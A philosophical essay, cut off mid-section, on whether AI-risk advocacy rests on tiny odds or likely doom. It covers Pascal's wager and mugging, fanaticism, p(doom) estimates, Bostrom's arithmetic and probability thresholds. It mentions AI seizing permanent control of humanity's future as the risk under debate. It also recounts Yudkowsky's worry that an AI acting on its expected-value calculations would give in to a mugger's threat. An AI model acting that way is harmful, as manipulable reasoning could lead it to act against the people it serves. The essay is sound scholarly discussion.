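# Tiny Odds or Likely Doom: Two Ways of Arguing for Action on AI Risk

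## Pascal's wager, Pascal's mugging and expected value

The debate over catastrophic AI risk concerns the possibility that AI systems more capable than people could kill everyone or permanently take control of the future away from humanity. Some people who want governments and companies to act on that possibility argue that catastrophe is likely, while others argue that it deserves action even if it is very unlikely, because so much would be lost. The second kind of argument goes back to the seventeenth-century mathematician Blaise Pascal, and philosophers have distrusted it for almost as long.

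Suppose an advocate tells a friend that AI will probably kill everyone and, when the friend doubts it, replies that even a tiny chance would justify action. Something similar happens in the introduction to *Why Did We Stop Talking About The AI Apocalypse?*, a podcast episode from the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy. The host describes *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book by the AI researchers Nate Soares and Eliezer Yudkowsky, as arguing that the current path will "almost certainly" end the human species. The host then adds that if there is "even a chance" Soares is right, people should hear him out. That remark is the host's own. When the podcast Clearer Thinking asked Soares whether superhuman AI would kill everyone, he said yes, if people build it with anything like modern methods.

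The advocate's first statement is a forecast, which evidence about AI can support or undermine. If it is right, little further argument is needed, because nearly everyone wants to avoid a probable death. The second statement is a claim about how to choose under uncertainty, and someone could accept or reject it whether they think catastrophe is likely or AI is almost certainly harmless. A person can hold both statements without contradiction, but the reasons for one don't support the other.

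### Expected value

People usually support the second statement by calculating expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. Hájek and Jackson give a simple example in *Pascalian Expectations and Explorations*. Someone offers you a bet on a fair coin in which you win $10 if it lands heads and pay $1 if it lands tails. The expected value of the bet is (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × −1) = $4.50, and the expected value of declining is zero, so you should take it. You can't win $4.50 on a single toss, but you would average roughly that much per toss if you played many times.

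The same arithmetic works for lives. The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, reasons that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, the expected number of lives saved would be over eight million, which is a thousandth of everyone now alive. (Gowers is counting how far the work lowers the risk, which is a separate quantity from how high the risk was to begin with.)

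The rule is contentious because it lets the size of a benefit make up for its improbability without limit. It gives the same value to saving one life for certain, a one-in-a-thousand chance of saving a thousand, and a one-in-a-billion chance of saving a billion. If the last option could save two billion, the rule would rank it above the certain rescue.

### Pascal's wager

In the notes that became the *Pensées*, Pascal set aside proofs of God's existence and argued that believing is the better bet because the possible prize is infinite. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pascal's Wager* lays the argument out as a decision table, where *p* is your probability that God exists and *f₁*, *f₂* and *f₃* are any finite values.

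| | God exists (*p*) | God does not exist (1 − *p*) | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wager for God | ∞ | *f₁* | ∞ |
| Wager against God | *f₂* | *f₃* | finite |

Any positive number multiplied by infinity is infinity, so the top row has the higher expected value whenever *p* is above zero, whether *p* is a half or one in a trillion.

One standard objection is that there are many possible gods. Diderot observed in 1746 that an imam could reason in just the same way, and J. L. Mackie later added the Anabaptists, the Mormons and the worshippers of Odin. James Cargile extended the list to infinity by proposing, for every real number *x*, a god who likes contemplating *x* above all else. If each of these gods offers an infinite reward, the wager gives no reason to choose one over another. Defenders reply that you should break the tie by picking the most probable god. The blog post *Where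 Does Pascal's Wager Fail?* also doubts that rival gods ever cancel exactly. It argues that a god who punishes Christians takes longer to describe than the Christian one, because the description must include all of Christianity plus a reversal, and that the existence of billions of believers may fit one hypothesis better than the other. These replies may well restore a ranking, but that ranking depends on judging which god is likelier, a question on which Pascal himself had said that "reason can decide nothing".

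The other objection concerns the infinite reward. Hájek (2003) points out in *Waging War on Pascal's Wager* that you could toss a coin and wager for God only if it lands heads. Your expected value is then half of infinity plus half of something finite, which is still infinity. It is also infinite if you wager for God only when a die lands six, or only when your lottery ticket wins. Even ignoring the question and going for a beer has infinite expected value, because there is some positive probability that you will end up a believer anyway. Since every action has the same infinite expected value, the calculation gives no reason to choose one over another. The wager was powerful because infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, but for Hájek this same property undermines it.

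Some philosophers try to repair the wager by pointing out that anyone would prefer a 90 per cent chance of an infinite good to a 10 per cent chance of it. That seems right, but it requires a kind of infinity that gets smaller when multiplied by a probability. Pascal thought of salvation as a good to which nothing could be added, and Hájek and Jackson explain that it is hard for an infinity to have both properties. They also describe a simpler repair, making the reward finite. Pascal's audience is finite, so someone in it assigns the lowest positive probability to God, and a large enough finite reward will outweigh even that person's doubts.

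### Pascal's mugging

The finite version is also troubling. Yudkowsky (2007) named it in a blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*, where he imagines a stranger who says that unless you hand over five dollars, they will use magic powers from outside the simulation you live in to create and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people.

The arrows are a notation for very large numbers. One arrow is ordinary exponentiation, so 3↑3 is 3 × 3 × 3, or 27. Two arrows repeat the exponentiation, so 3↑↑3 is 3 to the power 27, or about 7.6 trillion. With three arrows, 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents made of about 7.6 trillion threes. The mugger's number uses four arrows.

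A sensible person will say that the threat is absurdly improbable, and more so the bigger it gets. The difficulty is how fast the probability can fall. Yudkowsky was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor in which a hypothesis loses half its probability for every extra bit in the shortest computer program that describes it. The length of the program counts, but not how long it runs or how much memory it uses. Adding an arrow lengthens the program only slightly. Say, for illustration, that each arrow costs eight bits, which divides the probability by 256, and score the first threat as 1:

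| Lives at stake | Relative probability | Product |
|---|---|---|
| 3↑3 = 27 | 1 | 27 |
| 3↑↑3 ≈ 7.6 trillion | 1/256 | about 30 billion |
| 3↑↑↑3 (the tower) | 1/65,536 | still immense beyond writing out |

So the product grows even though the probability shrinks at every step. Yudkowsky's example of a tiny probability is a decimal point followed by a string of zeros as long as the Bible, and then a 1. Multiplying that fraction by 3↑↑↑↑3 still gives, for practical purposes, 3↑↑↑↑3.

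The many-gods reply also doesn't answer the mugger as easily as it answers Pascal. Yudkowsky argues that infinite rewards are all the same size, so one can say that they cancel, but finite ones cancel only if the probabilities on each side match exactly. If paying makes the deaths even slightly less likely than refusing does, that difference, multiplied by 3↑↑↑↑3, outweighs everything else you care about.

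Yudkowsky did not think anyone should pay the mugger. He worried about an AI built to reason this way, because a person can dismiss the mugger but a program would act on whatever its calculation produced. He considered lowering the probability of any hypothesis that needs a vast amount of computation. That would stop the mugger, but it would also favour the idea that the galaxies are lights on a painted backdrop, which takes less computation than real galaxies. He wrote that he would sooner question his grasp of rationality than hand over the five dollars, and he left the problem for philosophers to solve.

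The philosopher Nick Bostrom took up the idea in a three-page dialogue, *Pascal's mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his gun offers to bring Pascal ten times the contents of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance of that at 1 in 1,000 and declines. The mugger raises the offer to 2,000 times. Pascal has a good answer. The wallet holds 10 livres, and a man who might possibly return with 100 is far less likely to return with 20,000. As long as the odds fall at least as fast as the offer rises, Pascal never has to pay.

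The mugger then claims magical powers, and asks how likely it is that he has them and will use them to keep any promise he makes, however extravagant. Pascal says 1 in 10 quadrillion. If Pascal makes a mistake, it is here, because he has named a single probability that covers promises of every size. The wallet is worth one happy day to him, so a promise of 10 quadrillion extra happy days would make the deal exactly fair. The mugger offers 1,000 quadrillion, which gives an expected return of 100 days, and Pascal hands over the wallet. When Pascal raises his doubts about infinite values, the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

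Bostrom offers no solution either, but his dialogue shows that Pascal assumes twice as many happy days are always twice as good, without limit, and that risk and delay do not matter. Someone who thinks there is a limit to how good an outcome can be will refuse the mugger's offer. Another way to justify refusing is to treat very small probabilities as zero. Hájek and Jackson show why this is harder than it sounds with a case in which a warlord will release a medicine that saves millions of lives if you hand over your wallet and it snows in Los Angeles next week. Snow there is very unlikely, yet handing over your wallet seems much more reasonable than giving it to the mugger, and it is not clear that any cut-off would sort the two cases correctly.

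Decision theorists call the underlying view fanaticism: a modest good you could have for certain is always worse than a gamble on some large enough finite good, however small the chance of winning, as long as it is above zero. Many people find this absurd, but the alternatives have problems too, and Hájek and Jackson regard the issue as open. Fanaticism matters for AI because the prize need not be magical. In *Pascal's Mugger Strikes Again* (Balfour 2021), the mugger is in a pub, wants a pint, and appeals to the long-term future of humanity.

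### Three ranges of probability

The alley and the snowstorm both involve long odds, but people also use "mugging" for cases where the odds are not long. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging*, the term applies only when the stakes are very high and the probability is very small, and people sometimes misapply it to anything with high stakes. To put the probabilities on one scale, the third column below gives the number of times in a row a fair coin would have to land heads for an equally unlikely result.

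| Range | Probability | Heads in a row |
|---|---|---|
| Minute | around 1 in a sextillion (1 followed by 21 zeros) | about 70 |
| Small but ordinary | 1 in a million to 1 in 100 | about 20 down to 7 |
| Large | 10 per cent and up | about 3 or fewer |

Bostrom's 1 in 10 quadrillion is about the chance of 53 heads in a row, so it is near the minute end of the scale. Nothing Pascal could observe in the alley would tell him whether the chance was closer to 53 heads or 70, yet whether he should take the deal depends on it. At 70 heads, or about 1 in a sextillion, the mugger's final offer is worth an expected thousandth of a happy day, and Pascal should keep his wallet, though the mugger could raise the offer again. People buy fire insurance against small but ordinary risks, and nobody thinks of that as a Pascal's mugging.

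Most estimates of AI risk are well above the minute range. The security researcher Andrew Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, cites a study in which the median superforecaster, someone with a strong record in forecasting contests, put extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38 per cent, about the chance of tossing eight heads in a row. The AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026), in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, puts the chance that everyone dies at about 50 per cent, the chance of heads on a single toss. The scale has a gap between 1 and 10 per cent, where any figure is a serious risk by ordinary standards. The phrase "even a tiny chance" covers the far wider gap below 1 in a million. The advocate's friend might act on a chance of 1 in 1,000 and still refuse to act on 1 in a sextillion.

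### What p(doom) measures

People often call such an estimate their p(doom), meaning their best guess at the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) collected several, the highest being 99.99 per cent, from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Some people mean that every human dies, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, whose estimate appears in Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), meant extinction when he gave odds of over 10 per cent. Dario Amodei, the company's chief executive, gave 10 to 25 per cent for the broader category of a "catastrophic outcome".

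P(doom) is most ambiguous when it comes to outcomes in which people survive but never regain control. As a discussion under the LessWrong post *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)* shows, such permanent disempowerment counts as an existential risk on Bostrom's definition, although many people would not call it doom. Someone who gives a 5 per cent chance to extinction and a further 60 per cent to disempowerment could therefore honestly report a p(doom) of either 5 or 65 per cent.

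The estimates also cover different time spans. Hubinger's figure covers the next decade and the superforecasters' runs to 2100, while Lohn notes that other questions ask about the next five years. The difference matters because a steady risk of 10 per cent per decade would add up to more than half by the end of the century. People may also expect the risk to change over time. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Stop talking about p(doom)* describes people who think that today's language models will never reach human-level intelligence but that whatever eventually does will be hard to control. They could consistently give a high figure for 2100 and a low one for 2030.

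Finally, some figures are conditional. Soares's "yes" was about what happens if people build superhuman AI with something like current methods. Someone who expects an international treaty to prevent that could agree with Soares completely and still report a low p(doom).

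## The argument that even tiny odds of catastrophe justify action

Bostrom's best-known argument for reducing existential risk hardly depends on which estimate of p(doom) is right, because it rests mostly on the size of the future that a catastrophe would destroy. He made it in two papers, ten years apart.

### Bostrom's arithmetic

Bostrom (2003), in *Astronomical Waste*, points out that stars are burning while nobody uses their energy. If people could one day settle the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that contains our own, they would have roughly ten trillion (10¹³) stars. If ten billion people could live around each star, 10²³ could be alive at once, and each second of delay in settling the supercluster would lose more than ten trillion potential lives. If minds can run on computers, the loss is about 10²⁹ potential lives a second.

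Bostrom thinks that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should care far more about safety than about developing technology quickly. Galaxies last for billions of years, and nothing we do is likely to move the date of space settlement by more than a few decades. Cutting the risk of never settling at all by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years, since one per cent of a billion years is ten million years.

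He spelled out his assumptions in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013). With the expected-value rule made explicit, the argument runs roughly like this:

1. A human life usually has significant positive value.
2. Value adds up, so two similar lives are worth twice as much as one.
3. A life counts the same whenever someone lives it, and whether or not that person exists yet.
4. If humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, at least 10¹⁶ more people could live.
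5. The value of an action is its expected value, however small the probabilities.
6. So even a tiny cut in the probability of existential catastrophe is worth more than almost any ordinary good deed.

Bostrom gets 10¹⁶ future lives by assuming that Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people throughout. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a century each. He then considers lowering existential risk by one millionth of one percentage point, or one in a hundred million (10⁻⁸). Multiplying 10¹⁶ by 10⁻⁸ gives 10⁸, or 100 million, expected lives.

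This is his conservative case, with no space travel and no minds on computers. Including both, he gets 10⁵² possible lives. He gives that figure a 1 per cent chance of being right, leaving 10⁵⁰, and supposes that someone cuts the risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻²⁰. The product is 10³⁰ lives, but the paper prints a hundred billion times a billion, which is 10²⁰. This error understates his case by a factor of ten billion without changing his conclusion, which suggests how little the argument depends on getting any one input right.

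The tiny numbers in this argument are the amounts by which action would reduce the risk, not the baseline risk itself. Bostrom reported that people who had studied the question typically put total existential risk this century at 10 to 20 per cent, while stressing how subjective such estimates are. He also argued that very low estimates deserve distrust because the analysis behind them may be wrong. Suppose scientists calculate that some disaster has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their analysis is badly flawed, and a 1 in 100 chance of disaster if it is, the overall probability is about 1 in 100,000, ten thousand times their figure.

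### How much future is there to lose?

Many people reject the third premise. They think that we owe a great deal to people who exist or will exist, but that failing to create a happy person doesn't wrong anyone. If only the eight billion people now alive count, cutting the risk by 10⁻⁸ saves an expected 80 lives.

Bostrom considered a view of this kind in 2003. Extinction would take perhaps 40 years of life from each living person, a loss he put in the same broad class as world poverty and disease, so preventing it would be very important but would not outweigh everything else. He added that some people alive today might live long enough to benefit from the settlement of galaxies, and argued that it would be overconfident to put the chance of this below about 1 per cent. If the chance is at least that high, the expected benefit even to existing people could be astronomical. But someone who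 reasons this way has to care about speed as well as safety, since everyone now alive would die of old age during a long delay.

The effective altruist Ryan Carey takes a middle position in *A response to Matthews on AI Risk* (2015), arguing that you need not count future people equally. If each of the next dozen generations matters only a tenth as much as ours, together they still matter more than ours. That makes extinction much worse than the deaths alone, though the total is far below 10¹⁶.

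The philosopher David Thorstad disputes the fourth premise. In *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, he argues that estimates like Bostrom's are inflated, partly because of how they treat risk that accumulates over time. A billion years is ten million centuries, and humanity would have to survive all of them to reach the full 10¹⁶ lives. If the risk stayed at 1 in 100 per century, we could expect to last only about another hundred centuries. With a billion people alive at a time, that is 10¹¹ lives.

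| Lives at stake | Number | Expected lives saved by cutting this century's risk by 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|---|
| People alive now | 8 billion | 80 |
| Future with a steady risk of 1 in 100 per century | 10¹¹ | 1,000 |
| Future with a steady risk of 1 in 1,000 per century | 10¹² | 10,000 |
| Bostrom's conservative case | 10¹⁶ | 100 million |
| Bostrom's larger case, at 1 per cent | 10⁵⁰ | 10⁴² |

If the risk is high and stays high, humanity's expected future is shorter and the tiny-odds argument is weaker. Someone who thinks the risk is high can still expect a vast future if they think the danger will fall sharply after the next century or two. Bostrom believes something like this. He expects humanity to have a good chance of fulfilling its potential once it safely reaches what he calls technological maturity. But most of the 10¹⁶ lives depend on that prediction about the very distant future.

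### Who actually makes this argument?

In Vox's *I spent a weekend at Google talking with nerds about charity* (2015), the journalist Dylan Matthews reported on Effective Altruism Global, a conference for people who try to find the most effective ways of doing good. He wrote that several attendees called global poverty a "rounding error" next to the danger from AI. When he raised doubts, people commonly responded that even a "very, very, very small likelihood" of reducing AI risk would beat fighting poverty, given 10⁵² possible future people. Matthews objected that you could defend almost anything this way. The blog post *My expected value is bigger than yours* (2021) reprints his example, a version of Pascal's mugging in which a wizard offers to save humanity from extinction for $10.

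Another attendee wrote under Carey's reply that he had heard the same argument at the conference. So people did make the argument, although neither account identifies them or shows that anyone working on AI relied on it. In his own talk at the event, *Astronomical stakes* (2015), Bostrom returned to the cost of delaying technology.

People also disagreed about whether Bostrom endorsed the argument. In December 2015 Robert Wiblin complained in a post, *Saying 'AI safety research is a Pascal's Mugging' isn't a strong response*, that critics were wrong to dismiss the research on those grounds. In the comments, one reader quoted a *New Yorker* profile that described Bostrom as arguing that even the tiniest step against extinction was nearly infinitely valuable. Another participant had asked Bostrom, who denied putting it that way to the journalist. A third pointed out that the calculations came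 from Bostrom's 2013 paper, and a defender then granted that he had written the argument up "for consideration".

Both sides can find support in the paper. Bostrom introduces the conclusion about the tiniest reductions with "One might consequently argue", and in a note he warns that extremely small chances raise important unresolved issues, citing his own dialogue about the mugger. The rule he draws from the passage is to maximise the probability of avoiding existential catastrophe, and he calls it a rule of thumb. But he also writes that reducing existential risk should be a dominant consideration whenever we act from an impersonal concern for humankind.

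Bostrom endorsed the expected-value arithmetic and the priority it gives to existential risk, but left open whether anyone should trust that arithmetic when the probabilities are tiny.

### The case for fanaticism

If the chance is small enough, following the arithmetic means accepting fanaticism. Philosophers who defend fanaticism mostly do so by showing what you have to believe to reject it. The best-known demonstration is *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values*, by Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas.

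You are about to die, and you hold a ticket that will certainly give you one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. That looks like an excellent trade. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999.

| Trades made | Years on the ticket | Chance that it works |
|---|---|---|
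| 0 | 1 | certain |
| 1 | 10 | 99.9 per cent |
| 2 | 100 | 99.8 per cent |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 90 per cent |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 37 per cent |
| 10,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ | 1 in 22,000 |
| 50,000 | 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ | about 1 in 5 sextillion |

After 50,000 trades, you have swapped a certain year of life for a chance of survival about equal to that of flipping 72 heads in a row, so you will almost certainly die that night. Each trade seemed to be an improvement, yet the last ticket seems much worse than the one you started with.

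Beckstead and Thomas show that there are three ways to respond. You can be reckless and accept that the last ticket is the best. You can be timid and refuse at least one of the trades. Or you can give up transitivity, the principle that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then A is better than C. You can then approve of every trade and still prefer your original ticket to the last one.

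Giving up transitivity leaves you open to exploitation. If you would pay a penny for each trade, and another to swap the last ticket for the first, someone could repeat the cycle of trades until you had no money left.

Timidity is more tempting, since you might think that nobody needs 10¹⁰⁰ years of life. But a timid person has to say that at some point no prize, however large, is worth a slightly greater risk. Rejecting only the tenfold prize isn't enough, because if some larger prize would justify each small loss of probability, the devil could offer that instead and the chain would continue. The same conclusion follows from limiting how good an outcome can be, the view that lets Pascal keep his wallet. That limit is harder to accept when the ticket saves other people, since the billionth person rescued has as much to lose as the first.

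Hayden Wilkinson's 2022 paper *In Defence of Fanaticism* describes further problems with rejecting fanaticism. Wilkinson imagines that you can give $2,000 either to buy mosquito nets, which will certainly save one life, or to fund speculative physics, which has a minute chance of making possible an endless number of blissful lives in the far future. Most people would buy the nets. But if your reason is that extra good counts for less the more good the world already contains, your choice may depend on how many people lived happily in ancient Egypt, which neither donation can affect. Wilkinson argues that you may even have to make a judgement that you know you would reject if you learned more. He concludes that accepting fanaticism is better.

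This is a serious defence, but it relies on the alternatives looking bad, and recklessness has an awkward consequence for anyone who uses it to argue for AI safety. A reckless person should prefer any chance of an infinite reward to every finite good, including all 10⁵² future lives. This brings back Pascal's wager, along with Hájek's objection that nearly everything you do has some chance of leading to the reward.

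You can also stop at different points in the chain. It reaches Bostrom's one in a hundred million after about 18,400 trades, and his 10⁻²⁰ after about 46,000. Someone might reasonably accept the first gamble and refuse the second, though they would have to explain what changed in between.

### Adding zeroes

The objections so far take the tiny probability as given, but Matthews also had no faith that people understood the risk well enough to know which tiny probability was right. Suppose you give $1,000 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the AI safety organisation that Yudkowsky founded. If the gift lowers the chance of extinction by 10⁻¹⁷, it saves an expected 10³⁵ lives and is a brilliant donation. If it lowers the chance by only 10⁻⁶⁵, it saves an expected 10⁻¹³ of a life and is useless.

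In *Stop Adding Zeroes*, the blogger Scott Alexander (2015) quotes this passage and replies that nobody should use a number like the smaller one. To show how small it is, he imagines that researchers are about to switch on a dangerous AI when a tornado carries off their leader, who is then hit by a meteorite and blown up by terrorists. The next presidential election is a tie between Trump and Sanders, and the dead leader had won the lottery twice in a row. Alexander multiplies rough odds for each event and gets about 10⁻⁶⁵. Anyone who gives the donation a chance that low is treating it as no more likely to help than this story is to happen.

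Alexander is right that Matthews picked the smaller number without much thought, but ruling out 10⁻⁶⁵ does not establish 10⁻¹⁷. With 10⁵² lives at stake, the donation saves one expected life only if it lowers the risk by at least 10⁻⁵², about the chance of 173 heads in a row. No one has a good feel for probabilities in this range.

An expected-value reasoner can answer that you needn't know which number is right. If you give each a 50 per cent chance, the donation still saves an expected 5 × 10³⁴ lives, because the larger number dominates the average. Carey makes the related point that doubts about whether AI is possible or dangerous are reasons to assign middling probabilities, not tiny ones. But averaging would help the mugger too, since he can always promise more lives.

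It is also unclear whether the donation would help. A commenter under Carey's post noted that safety research might speed up the development of the AI it is meant to guard against. If so, the donation's expected value depends on the difference between two tiny probabilities. Multiplying that difference by 10⁵² makes it enormous, but we still don't know whether it is positive or negative.

Alexander's asteroid example is a better reply. Astronomers can estimate the yearly chance of a giant impact fairly precisely, and the stakes are the same, so anyone who objects only to made-up probabilities should accept Bostrom's reasoning about asteroids. Matthews's complaint is therefore about the quality of the evidence on AI, and better evidence could in principle answer it.

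Matthews has since changed his mind about AI. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) says it is "extremely, extremely obvious that I was wrong" to dismiss a technology that did not yet exist. He doesn't return to the arithmetic, and he doesn't need to, because a person can decide that AI is a serious danger and still think that the attendees in Mountain View gave him a bad argument for it.

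### Poor evidence and large claims

Three years before Matthews, the computer scientist Nick Szabo warned against "Pascal's scams", his term for movements that ask people to hope for or fear very improbable outcomes with huge consequences. *Probability* (2013), a blog post, reprints the opening of his essay. Szabo observes that low probabilities in real life usually reflect poor evidence, unlike the known odds of a lottery. With poor evidence, you can't tell a 1 in 1,000 chance from a 1 in a billion chance. A little more information could change the estimate enormously, and he thinks it would more often lower it, because people have active and biased imaginations.

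Poor information also lets improbable claims multiply. If one vivid disaster with no good evidence behind it deserves your money, so do all the others that people could invent, and you can't pay to prevent them all. According to the LessWrong thread *Nick Szabo: Beware Pascal's Scams*, Szabo confirmed that he had in mind people who expected a technological singularity. He had also written that sceptics were not obliged to debunk "quasi-plausible catastrophic scenarios", or pay to prevent them, just because someone had thought them up. A reply in the thread objected that MIRI, then called the Singularity Institute, and Yudkowsky had both explicitly rejected Pascalian appeals. If that is right, Szabo's criticism doesn't apply to the institute, but it still applies to anyone who does argue from tiny odds.

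Szabo gives two example figures, and only the higher one, 1 in 1,000, is a small but ordinary risk. If we can't tell which figure is right, that is a reason to look for more evidence, but it doesn't show that the lower one is right.

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, turned a similar suspicion into a formula in his 2011 post *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally*. The formula combines a new estimate of how much good an action will do with a prior, which is an earlier belief about how much good actions usually do. The less reliable the estimate, the closer the result stays to the prior.

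Suppose the prior is a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and someone gives you an estimate of *X* with a standard error that is also *X*. The standard way to combine them is to weight each by one over the square of its error, so the prior gets a weight of 1 and the estimate a weight of 1/*X*². The adjusted value is *X*/(*X*² + 1).

| Claimed value, with an equally large error | Value after adjustment |
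|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 |
| 10 | about 0.1 |
| 1,000 | about 0.001 |

If your uncertainty about a claim grows as the claim becomes more extravagant, then more extravagant claims should persuade you less. In the thought experiment known as Pascal's mugging, a mugger asks for your money and promises an enormous reward in return. Under this condition, he can't make his offer more persuasive by promising a larger reward.

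The result depends heavily on using a bell curve as the prior. On that prior, an action a thousand times better than the usual spread is practically impossible, so only extraordinary evidence could persuade you that you had found one. If very good actions are rare but not that rare, the adjustment is smaller and a large estimate can stay large. Critics on LessWrong objected that Karnofsky had no grounds for being so confident that huge effects never happen. He answered that his prior was about how good an action is compared with the alternatives, not how many lives it saves. Helping one person now may also affect the far future, through what that person and their descendants do.

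Bostrom had made much the same point in 2013, when he wrote that saving a billion lives would almost certainly matter more through its indirect effect on existential risk, good or bad, than through the lives themselves. If ordinary good deeds also have a small chance of changing the whole future, the astronomical number appears on both sides of the comparison, so what matters is which action changes the odds more. Karnofsky did not think this ruled out charities working on existential risk, but he wanted them to make a strong case for their impact and objected to any that offered little beyond the size of the stakes.

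*Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (Russell 2022) continues Bostrom's dialogue. A friend advises Pascal to account for possible errors in his expected value estimates, and they discuss how well this would protect him from the next mugger.

Hiller and Hasan, in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, propose a narrower test that keeps ordinary expected value. You may discount a tiny chance of a great reward if there are many similar chances on the other side that nobody has pointed out to you. Pascal can discount the mugger's promise because, for all he knows, some other magician will reward him for keeping his wallet. The same test doesn't let us discount the chance that telescopes will help prevent an asteroid strike, since nobody has any reason to think that building telescopes attracts asteroids. Whether it lets us discount the benefits of AI safety work depends on whether we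 have some reason to think the work is more likely to prevent a catastrophe than to cause one.

### Ignoring very small chances

The simplest response is to treat any probability below some threshold as zero. In the eighteenth century the naturalist Buffon suggested 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within a day, a risk such men don't worry about. In *How to Avoid Maximizing Expected Utility* (2019), Bradley Monton defends ignoring tiny probabilities and sets his own threshold at about 1 in 2 quadrillion. Nicholas Smith makes the weaker claim that a rational person is allowed to ignore tiny probabilities but need not.

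Monton's threshold is below most of the risks people care about, but it excludes the mugger's offer in Bostrom's dialogue, since the mugger had a 1 in 10 quadrillion chance of keeping his promise. It would also exclude Bostrom's probability of 10⁻²⁰ but not his one in a hundred million, whereas Buffon's threshold would exclude both.

That spread is one of the difficulties, because there seems to be no principled reason to draw the line in one place and not another. Whether a risk passes the threshold also depends on the period you measure it over. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Pascal's mugging* points out that a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe per century is the same as about 1 in 5.2 billion per minute. With a threshold of one in a million, you would act on the risk if you measured it per century and ignore it if you measured it per minute. A defender can reply that you should always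 add up the risk over the whole period your decision affects. That seems sensible, but someone then has to decide how long that period is and whose decisions to count together.

Voting raises the same problem. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* puts your chance of casting the deciding vote between 1/n and 10/n, where n is the number of voters. If everyone ignored chances below one in a million, nobody would vote in an electorate of more than ten million, even though the result would matter to all of them.

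Petra Kosonen has examined the idea of discounting, or ignoring, small probabilities in the most detail. *Probability Discounting and Money Pumps* shows that people who do this can be led through a series of trades that is certain to leave them worse off, and she counts this against discounting. Elsewhere she argues that even if we discount small probabilities, we still have reason to give great weight to the far future.

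For AI, much depends on whether you compare the threshold with the risk itself or with how much one person can change it. The superforecasters' median estimate of 0.38 per cent for extinction by 2100 is 38 times Buffon's threshold, the strictest of those above. But a $1,000 donation may well change that risk by less than 1 in 10,000, and perhaps by less than 1 in 2 quadrillion. A donor could therefore be right to take the danger seriously and also, on Monton's rule, right to ignore the effect of their own gift.

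## Advocates who call the risk large and reject Pascal's reasoning

Many people who work on AI risk reject arguments based on tiny odds. The best known is Yudkowsky, who named Pascal's mugging. He has said repeatedly that people should not defend AI safety work by multiplying a minute probability by an enormous payoff, and he thinks the danger is likely enough to make that argument unnecessary.

### Large stakes and small probabilities

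Yudkowsky (2009), in *The Pascal's wager fallacy fallacy*, recalls saying over lunch that if an infinite future is possible, losing it would outweigh all your finite mistakes. Someone asked whether this was a form of Pascal's wager. He had often heard the same reply to cryonics, the practice of freezing people at death in the hope that later medicine can revive them. When an advocate says that a revived person might live another thousand years, a sceptic calls the argument Pascal's wager.

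Yudkowsky thinks Pascal's wager fails because the probability is tiny and because equally improbable gods offer opposite rewards for the same act, not because the prize is large. In his view, the sceptic hears of a large payoff, thinks of Pascal, and assumes without checking that the probability must be tiny too. Yudkowsky believes cryonics has a substantial chance of working on ordinary scientific grounds. If the brain stores memories in the way neuroscientists now think, and technology keeps improving, revival should be possible. Someone might wake up in a dystopia instead, but he considers that much less likely, so it doesn't cancel the benefit.

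One reader objected that advocates often describe the payoff without giving a probability, in which case the comparison with Pascal seems fair. Another thought the advocates' estimates were unsound, so cryonics still looked like Pascal's wager to him. Yudkowsky's point holds despite both objections, but they limit its usefulness. If whether an argument is Pascalian depends on the probability, two people who disagree about the probability will also disagree about whether the argument is Pascalian, and neither can settle the disagreement by applying or rejecting the label.

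Yudkowsky later repeated the point in a LessWrong comment that begins by saying three times, in capitals, *PASCAL’S WAGER IS DEFINED BY LOW PROBABILITIES NOT BY LARGE PAYOFFS*. His opponent pointed out that Pascal had started from a probability of one half, and gave the example of someone who says there is a 50 per cent chance, mostly because nobody knows, that 10³⁰ people will die unless you give them money. You don't believe the 50 per cent, but you pay anyway because a far smaller chance seems to be enough. Yudkowsky answered that the wager would make much more sense if the probability really were a half, and that people call it a fallacy because later versions claim to work at much lower probabilities. He is right about the definition, but the opponent's example shows that an argument that quotes a high probability can still be Pascalian if the listener doesn't believe something close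 to that number.

### Fermi's ten per cent

Yudkowsky returned to the subject in 2013 with a story from Richard Rhodes's history *The Making of the Atomic Bomb*. The physicist Leo Szilard wanted Enrico Fermi to take seriously the idea that a nuclear chain reaction might make a new kind of weapon possible. Fermi's response was "Nuts!" Szilard and another physicist, Isidor Rabi, went to ask him why. Fermi said that a chain reaction was a remote possibility, and when Rabi asked what he meant by remote, Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent is not remote if we may die of it, and that he would get excited if a doctor gave him those odds of dying of pneumonia.

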